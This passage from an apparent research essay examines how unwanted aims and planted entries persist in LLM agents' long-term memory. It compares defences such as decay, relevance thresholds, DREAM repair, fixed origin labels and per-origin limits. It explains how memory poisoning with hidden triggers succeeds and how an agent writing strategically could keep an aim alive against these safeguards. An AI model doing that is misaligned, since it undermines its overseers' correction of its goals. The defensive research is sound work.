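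Decay can erase the correction while the aim stays in memory. Suppose a user tells the research assistant on day 1 to stop favouring the unwanted topic, and every entry expires after 28 days. The agent reads the aim on day 20 and mentions it in a new note, which lasts until day 48. From day 29 on, the agent has the aim in its memory without the correction. The agent is probably less likely to copy a correction, because obeying one means leaving something out, which gives it nothing to write about.

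Decay that ignores content removes good entries along with bad ones. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) tested this in a simulation with ten topics whose importance changed over 100 steps. Signal-to-noise here measures how much of the memory concerns topics that currently matter, and regret is the total shortfall from the best possible decisions.

| Forgetting rule | Entries kept | Signal-to-noise | Regret |
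|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 0.666 | 7.98 |
| Fixed half-life of about 18 steps | 22.8 | 0.614 | 7.19 |
| Based on content | 11.0 | 0.734 | 5.44 |

With the fixed half-life, the agent's memory was less relevant than with no forgetting, although its decisions improved slightly. The content-based rule did best. It mainly forgot beliefs that new evidence contradicted or other entries repeated, and it protected those on currently important topics. But evidence rarely contradicts a goal, so such a rule might keep a stray aim. The paper also warns that someone could make a required record look redundant so that the agent forgets it.

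### When one reading is enough

The model counts copies of an aim, but an aim may do its harm the first time the agent reads it. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, measured how strongly a few irrelevant memories can affect an agent's actions. Their benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 scenarios in which an agent chooses settings for a professional tool. The memories describe the user's private life. In one scenario, a user who likes to skim novels asks for a large update to a product catalogue, and the agent must choose between a quick check and a thorough one.

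The researchers gave each model five or six memories that shared a personal trait, such as impatience or thrift, or the same number of neutral ones, and measured the share of critical settings that became worse than in a run without memory. Across eight models, the share was 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. The effect was also large when three common memory systems selected what to store and retrieve. With GPT-5.4, the share was 0.35 to 0.41, depending on the system. These systems often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction.

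Dabas and colleagues designed the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does. A love of skimming novels resembles a stray aim, though it isn't one, because in both cases a stored text changes the agent's work in a way that nobody asked for.

One of their tests, relevant to diverse selection, used the 21 scenarios about impatience and varied how many memories were biased while keeping the total fixed. With no biased memories, both models tested had a rate of 0.07. With a quarter of the memories biased, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was already 0.88, about the same as with all of them biased. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually, to 0.31 when all were biased. Reducing an aim from three places to one might therefore help with a model like GPT-5.4 but do almost nothing with one like Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories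 helped only partly, lowering GPT-5.4's average across all 105 scenarios from 0.50 to 0.33.

If the harness loads the whole memory into every session, changes to the ranking have no effect, just as with pinned blocks. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that chat assistants commonly load memory this way. Other notes are also unlikely to crowd out a stray aim. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that unwanted goals in memory could stay effective after many unrelated sessions had added notes.

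### Stricter retrieval

A harness can also require a closer match before it retrieves anything. PersistBench shows how much this can hurt performance. Each of its 500 test cases has a question and 4 to 16 stored facts about a user. In 200 cases, the assistant should ignore facts from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, it should answer objectively even though the memory records what the user believes, and a failure counts as sycophancy. In the last 100, the assistant needs the memory to answer well.

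When the whole memory was in the context, the median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for unrelated facts, 98% for sycophancy and 16.5% for helpful memories. These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for difficult cases and partly because one bad answer in three counted as a failure in the first two groups.

The researchers then let the assistant see only memories whose cosine similarity to the question exceeded a threshold:

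| Average failure rate | No threshold | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts influence the answer | 50% | 0% |
| Sycophancy | 88% | 14% |
| Helpful memories go unused | 20% | 97% |

At the strict setting, the assistants worked almost without memory, which accounted for most of the protection. Similarity did little to separate harmful memories from helpful ones.

When a language model chose the relevant memories instead, failures from unrelated facts fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. But sycophancy hardly changed, perhaps because a user's belief about a topic looks relevant to a question about it. A stray aim about how to write outlines would look just as relevant to a request for an outline.

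Dabas and colleagues got a similar result with a relevance filter. It removed every biased memory in MemDrift, where the memories and the tasks came from clearly separate parts of life. They then tried it on 50 harder cases adapted from PersistBench. In one, the user asks about meal planning, and it helps to know that they follow Peter Singer's ethics, which suggests a vegetarian diet. Across these cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

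### Faster decay for suspicious entries

Decay does less damage to useful entries if it acts mainly on bad ones, but then the harness has to identify the bad ones. Sunil and colleagues tried a filter that gave each entry a trust score that fell with age. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 entries with the maximum score, and 54 of them were planted. In a simulation of later retrieval, the filter would have excluded none of the 54 planted entries.

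*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* reports much better results with DREAM, a method for repairing an agent's memory after an attack. DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding and measures how well the entry holds up, because earlier studies found that planted entries tend to be fragile. It flags entries that score well below the average. In each repair cycle, the weight that multiplies a flagged entry's similarity shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ), where

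λ = λ₀ · (1 + k · s) · (1 − c)

Here λ₀ is the basic decay rate, s is the suspicion built up against the entry, k sets how much suspicion counts, and c is the entry's record of appearing in successful tasks. An entry that passes the noise test and has a good record regains weight instead.

On the health-records agent with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM lowered the success rate of entries with hidden triggers from 100% to 2% and raised accuracy on normal tasks from 71% to 85%. For entries planted through ordinary-looking requests, the success rate fell from 91% to 2% and accuracy rose from 70% to 77%.

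The paper also varied the decay rate, which is the nearest thing to a test of an unwanted entry with and without decay. These are the results for hidden triggers on the same agent:

| Basic decay rate λ₀ | Attack success | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 2–4% | 69–85% |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 99% | 72–78% |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 1–2% | 70–71% |

Decay clearly made a difference, but the formula doesn't explain the jump back to 99%, so the table doesn't establish a safe range. The attack failed on a second agent, which answers general-knowledge questions, even with λ₀ at zero, so decay can't explain the protection there.

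Protecting the health-records agent required identifying the bad entries. When the researchers kept decay but removed the noise, no entry looked fragile, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

A stray aim that the agent wrote itself may be harder to catch, because its embedding may be ordinary and the agent may do good work while following it. With λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10 and s = 0.5, one cycle cuts a flagged entry's weight to 9% of its previous value if c is 0, but only to 79% if c is 0.9. An aim that accompanies successful tasks would therefore fade slowly even if DREAM flagged it.

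### The missing experiment

These studies test similar conditions, but none follows a stray aim through an agent's sessions with and without a countermeasure. Sung and colleagues switched MMR on and off but measured search results. The importance ratings in *Prompt Infection* are only a rough stand-in for an access boost. The decay test in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* used entries that an attacker had planted. There is not even a close substitute for a test of random retrieval or of audits of retrieval concentration.

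A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could put the same harmless but unwanted aim into many copies of a realistic memory store, give every copy the same few months of tasks, and change one retrieval rule at a time. They would count both the new entries that repeat the aim and the tasks that the aim changes, since a rule might reduce one without the other. They would also need to check that the agent still does ordinary tasks well and obeys corrections. If the aim normally survived in half of the stores, they would need about 55 stores per rule for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to a quarter.

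## When the agent writes its memories strategically

In the simple model of a spreading aim, the chance p that reading an entry leads to a new copy was fixed. An agent trying to keep an aim alive could raise p by restating the aim more often, and it could word its entries to match more requests. The safeguards then have to work against the agent's own choices as well as against chance.

### Three causes of the same pattern

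A store can come to keep returning one aim, in broad wording that matches almost any request, through selection alone and without any plan. Suppose 10% of the agent's notes about the aim happen to have broad wording, and copies keep the wording of the original. The harness retrieves each broad note 30 times and each narrow one 10 times, and each retrieval has a 5% chance of producing a copy. A broad note then leaves 1.5 copies on average and a narrow one 0.5, so the ratio of broad to narrow notes triples with every generation. The share of broad notes rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar process for skills, in which a procedure the agent reuses becomes part of the evidence it learns the next one from.

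Training can also cause the pattern if it rewards memory operations. In *Mem-α* (2025), a model learns to insert, update and delete entries, and its reward depends on how well a separate process can answer questions from the finished store. *DeltaMem* (2026) uses the reward

0.1 · format + 0.1 · retrieval + 0.8 · quality of the updated memory

where the retrieval part checks whether the model recalls the relevant existing entries when it adds or updates one. *From Player to Master* (2026) trains a model that writes notes for a game-playing agent, and credits each update with the reward from the next game. *DeltaMem* scores each update straight away, mostly by comparing the new state of the memory with a generated reference, while *Mem-α* and *From Player to Master* reward a model for what its notes do later. Rewarding later results suits the purpose of a memory, but it may also teach the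 model to write notes that are easy to retrieve, whatever they contain.

Some training designs limit this side effect. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, include a penalty for growth in their reward because rewarding recall alone can favour storing too much. They also freeze the model that answers the test questions and the model that judges the answers, so the model writing the memories can increase its reward only by improving the store. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCOMPOSER*, trained only a separate model that selects and orders entries. The agent and its store stayed fixed, so this training cannot teach the agent to write for the selector. With the trained selector, a small Qwen agent completed 50.8% of customer-service tasks, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative and 33.5% without memory.

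The remaining cause is deliberate writing, in which the agent expects later sessions to read its notes and writes them so that its aim survives. All three causes could produce the same stored text, so a designer needs experiments to tell them apart. Comparing the model before and after memory training, each time with an empty store, would show whether training created the habit. The designer could test for deliberate writing by running the same tasks in two copies of the harness and telling the agent in only one that entries expire after a month. The announcement can't affect selection by chance, so an agent that restates the aim more often in that copy is adapting to the rule. An honest agent may also restate important facts before they expire, so the designer should also compare how often the agent restates useful facts of similar importance.

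A safeguard that works against deliberate writing should also work against the other two causes, so a cautious designer would plan for deliberate writing.

### Who sets which input

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) asks two questions about every write to memory: what triggered it, and what determined the content. Sometimes an explicit command determines the content, but often the model's own judgment does. The same questions apply to everything a safeguard uses as input:

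| Safeguard | Inputs the agent can affect | Inputs the harness can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse selection | Wording, and therefore similarity; number of entries | Origins, the similarity weight |
| Capped boost | Searches that retrieve an entry; reports of having used it | Access counts, the cap |
| Decay | Category and importance ratings; rewritten copies | Creation and expiry dates |
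| Random retrieval | Number of entries in the draw | Random seed, chance of each draw |
| Exploration bonus | Number of new entries | Access counts, including those that copies inherit |
| Audits | Wording; the agent's account of its work | Retrieval log, choice of what to review |

We can write the protection that a safeguard gives as S(a, h), where a stands for the inputs the agent sets and h for those the harness sets. Against an agent that writes strategically, the designer can count only on

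the lowest value of S(a, h) over every a the agent could choose

If S depends only on h, the inputs the agent cannot set, the guaranteed protection is the same as the ordinary protection. The more S depends on a, the inputs the agent can set, the further the guaranteed protection can fall below what a test with an honest agent would show.

Random retrieval, for example, favors sessions that write more entries. Suppose a store holds 1,000 entries from 50 sessions, and one session wrote 100 of them. The harness hides the random seed from the agent, so the agent can't predict a draw, but each draw still has a 10% chance of picking an entry from that session. If the harness first picks a session at random and then an entry from it, the chance is 2%, whether the session wrote one entry or 100.

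No number of searches can push the access boost above its cap, but the agent can still raise an entry's relevance by how it words the entry.

The harness has to store its own inputs where the agent's tools cannot change them. If a coding agent keeps its notes in ordinary files with the dates written at the top, it can edit the dates as well as the notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* criticises designs in which the agent alone generates and validates its memory, and proposes a separate layer that handles every read and write.

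A safeguard can withhold values such as the random seed from the agent, but it should still work when the agent knows everything else, including the rule, because an agent may be able to read the documentation or source code of its own harness. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, notes that many reputation systems rely on secret algorithms, avoiding high-stakes uses or side information about malicious users for protection, and compares this to cryptography before it had a formal theory.

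### Many identities, one source

Designers of online marketplaces and file-sharing networks faced the same problem earlier. Their systems score participants by what others report about them, and one person can open many accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that a network without a central authority cannot prevent people from holding multiple identities under realistic conditions. It can require each identity to prove effort, for example by solving a puzzle, but someone with ten times the minimum resources can then present ten identities. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent this either. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for them, anyone who gets q identities accepted can add as many more as they like.

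A scoring rule is symmetric if a participant's score depends only on the pattern of reports, not on who the participants are. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that under any symmetric rule, someone can gain rank by adding false identities. For example, an attacker could build a copy of the whole network out of false accounts, and a symmetric rule would have to give the copy of the top participant the same score as the original. Loiseau (2016) explains in *Network Economics* that the result holds even if the attacker can add only one identity. Rules that measure trust outward from a fixed, trusted starting point can avoid the problem.

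A scoring rule can stop false identities from outranking their creator and still put no limit on the total benefit the creator gets from them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) examined one such rule, which scores participants by how much trust can flow to them from a starting point. Similarly, in a memory store, ten entries with moderate scores can influence more tasks than one entry with a high score.

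In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami limit that total directly. Their algorithm, the Influence Limiter, tracks how much each rater's past ratings improved or worsened the system's predictions. On the next item, a rater can do at most this much damage:

c/n + the rater's net improvement so far

where n is the number of identities an attacker might have and c is the total damage the designer will accept. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. A rater whose ratings have reduced the error by 0.30 can later add up to 0.31, so the net damage never exceeds 0.01 per identity, or 1 for all 100.

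### What carries over to memory

A harness has an advantage over Douceur's networks because it is the central authority and can record where every entry came from. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe a trade-off between resisting false identities, covering many kinds of contribution, and working without a central authority, and an agent's memory doesn't need the last of these.

The clearest lesson is to set limits per origin instead of per entry. If the harness retrieves each entry at most five times a month, an aim recorded in ten wordings can still be retrieved 50 times. The total stays at five if a single limit covers the session where the aim first appeared and any copies that later sessions wrote with the aim in their context. Counting by clusters of similar entries works about as well for an honest agent, but a strategic agent could evade that limit by varying its wording.

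Credit should also come only from independent evidence. Five entries that agree are no better evidence than one if the agent wrote them all from the same web page. An agent's grades for its own work have a similar weakness, as the Echo Gap showed.

A write budget limits how much the agent can store per session. If the limit is five entries, each restatement of an aim takes the place of a note that might have helped with the work. The budget should also limit words, or the agent can put more into each entry. A budget slows repetition but doesn't prevent it, since the agent could still write 1,000 entries over 200 sessions.

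### One author for almost everything

Reputation systems assume that most participants are different people, so a limit on each source mainly affects someone with many accounts. In a memory store, one agent legitimately writes nearly every entry. If the harness treated the agent as a single source and limited it to a tenth of all retrievals, most of the memory would be useless.

Dividing the agent's writing by session, document or user avoids this but protects against less. If each of 200 sessions can account for at most 0.5% of retrievals, a mistake in one session, or a misleading document the agent read there, has little effect. But if the model tends to write the same aim in every session, that aim can still account for 100% of retrievals. The sessions are then like an unlimited supply of false identities, and Resnick and Sami proved that no useful recommender can withstand those.

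The Influence Limiter also depends on learning the truth later, when the user rates the item, and a goal never gets such a rating. An agent that does good work while following a stray goal would build up an allowance, and the harness might never record any damage to subtract from it. Resnick and Sami also measure only the immediate effect of each rating. They name indirect effects on later predictions as an open problem, but a goal lasts in a memory store through those later effects.

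Only a source outside the agent can deal with a tendency that runs through all its sessions. If the tendency concerns the agent's goals, that source is the user or the operator.

### Fixed origins in practice

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a design of this kind against content planted by outsiders. When the agent stores an entry, the harness labels it as coming from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted source. The label depends on how the information arrived, never on its content. If the agent rewrites something from an untrusted web page as its own note, the note keeps the untrusted label.

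Before a consequential action such as a payment, the harness checks where the important value, such as the recipient, came from. If it came from untrusted memory, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. The agent's own notes can inform its answers but cannot authorize such actions.

Louck compared this design with other defences on eight models from six companies. In the "hidden origin" attacks, the agent had summarised the planted content, a trusted tool had repeated it, or several planted items agreed with one another.

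| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Hidden-origin attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what each entry derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Fixed origins | 0% | 0% |

All four allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The fixed labels also worked with Mem0, which rewrites entries as it stores them. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 0% because the harness kept the labels in its own record instead of reading them from the text.

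The result follows closely from the design, since the harness blocks anything that lacks the right origin. It depends on correct labels, and a compromised tool that the harness treats as trusted would be a serious gap. The check doesn't cover ordinary answers, which planted memories still biased under every defence. In the research assistant example, it would not stop the agent from adding a section to an outline because of a stray aim.

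These tests support fixed origin labels as a defense against outsiders. It is a reasonable inference that the labels also help against an agent that writes strategically, because they don't depend on who chose the wording. The support for per-origin limits and write budgets comes mainly from reputation theory and arithmetic.

### What honest agents lose

The main drawback of Louck's design is that it interrupts the user. Without a defence, the agent carried out every legitimate action that relied on unconfirmed outside information, but with fixed origins it had to ask the user each time. If an agent takes 20 actions a day that rely on outside information, and two trusted sources confirm the information for 15 of them, the user has to approve the other five. Requiring three sources would mean more requests. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources, the share of tasks completed fell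 from 96% to 77%. The check itself takes about a millionth of a second, while asking a model to judge the content takes two seconds.

Limits on influence also discard good information. Resnick and Sami show that the loss for each honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c), and that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case. With c = 1, preparing for n = 10,000 false identities instead of 100 doubles the loss for each honest rater.

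Limits per origin could hurt an agent's memory more, because related facts often come from the same session. The LongMemEval question about film festivals needed six messages from three sessions. With a limit of one entry per session, the agent would have retrieved at most three of them and miscounted. It is safer to set strict limits on goals and standing instructions and none on facts.

Inherited dates can also make useful notes expire too early. Suppose entries expire after 28 days and every new note takes the date of the oldest entry in the context. A useful note that the agent writes on day 27, after reading an entry from day 0, would last one day. If only near-copies inherit the date, such notes last the full 28 days, but the harness again has to judge similarity from wording.

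Under a write budget, the writer omits details that may matter later. As Fei and colleagues point out, no later step can recover what the writer left out. A larger budget for sessions with many new facts would help, as long as the harness or the user grants it.

### Is it better to review the content?

Some researchers would put more effort into checking what enters the store than into ranking what is already there. *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that a small number of planted records made up a large fraction of what an agent retrieved for related requests. It recommends stronger guarantees about what an agent may write to memory, and vetting experiences before reuse. The case for checking entries is strong for stray aims, because most ranking rules leave at least one copy in the context, which can be enough to influence the agent.

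The difficulty is that a reviewer who reads only the text relies on an input the agent controls. Louck had a language model rate entries for maliciousness from 0 to 100 and varied the score at which the harness blocked them. The test used three models and hidden-origin attacks:

| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
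| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% |

No threshold stopped all the attacks without blocking legitimate work, because both kinds of entry looked harmless. But in a separate test with differently worded attacks, Claude Opus 4.1 as its own judge stopped all of them without losing any useful work, while GPT-5-chat stopped none. A better judge may do much better than the table suggests, but a stray aim such as "give this topic more room" contains nothing malicious for a judge to detect.

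A check for contradictions can also miss an unwanted goal. The write gate proposed in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* rejects updates that conflict with protected facts, but a goal can be unwanted without conflicting with any of them. The paper also warns that a strict gate could reject real changes, such as a user's new address.

Review works better when the reviewer knows something that isn't in the text. The user knows whether they asked for a goal, so their confirmation is independent evidence, whereas a second model's approval of the wording may not be. For goals, this kind of review should come before any change to the ranking. It also takes little effort, because an agent that writes 100 entries a day may record only a few new goals. But a person or program has to decide which entries are goals, and could miss an aim worded as a fact about the team. Limits per origin would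 still apply to that entry, because they don't depend on its wording.
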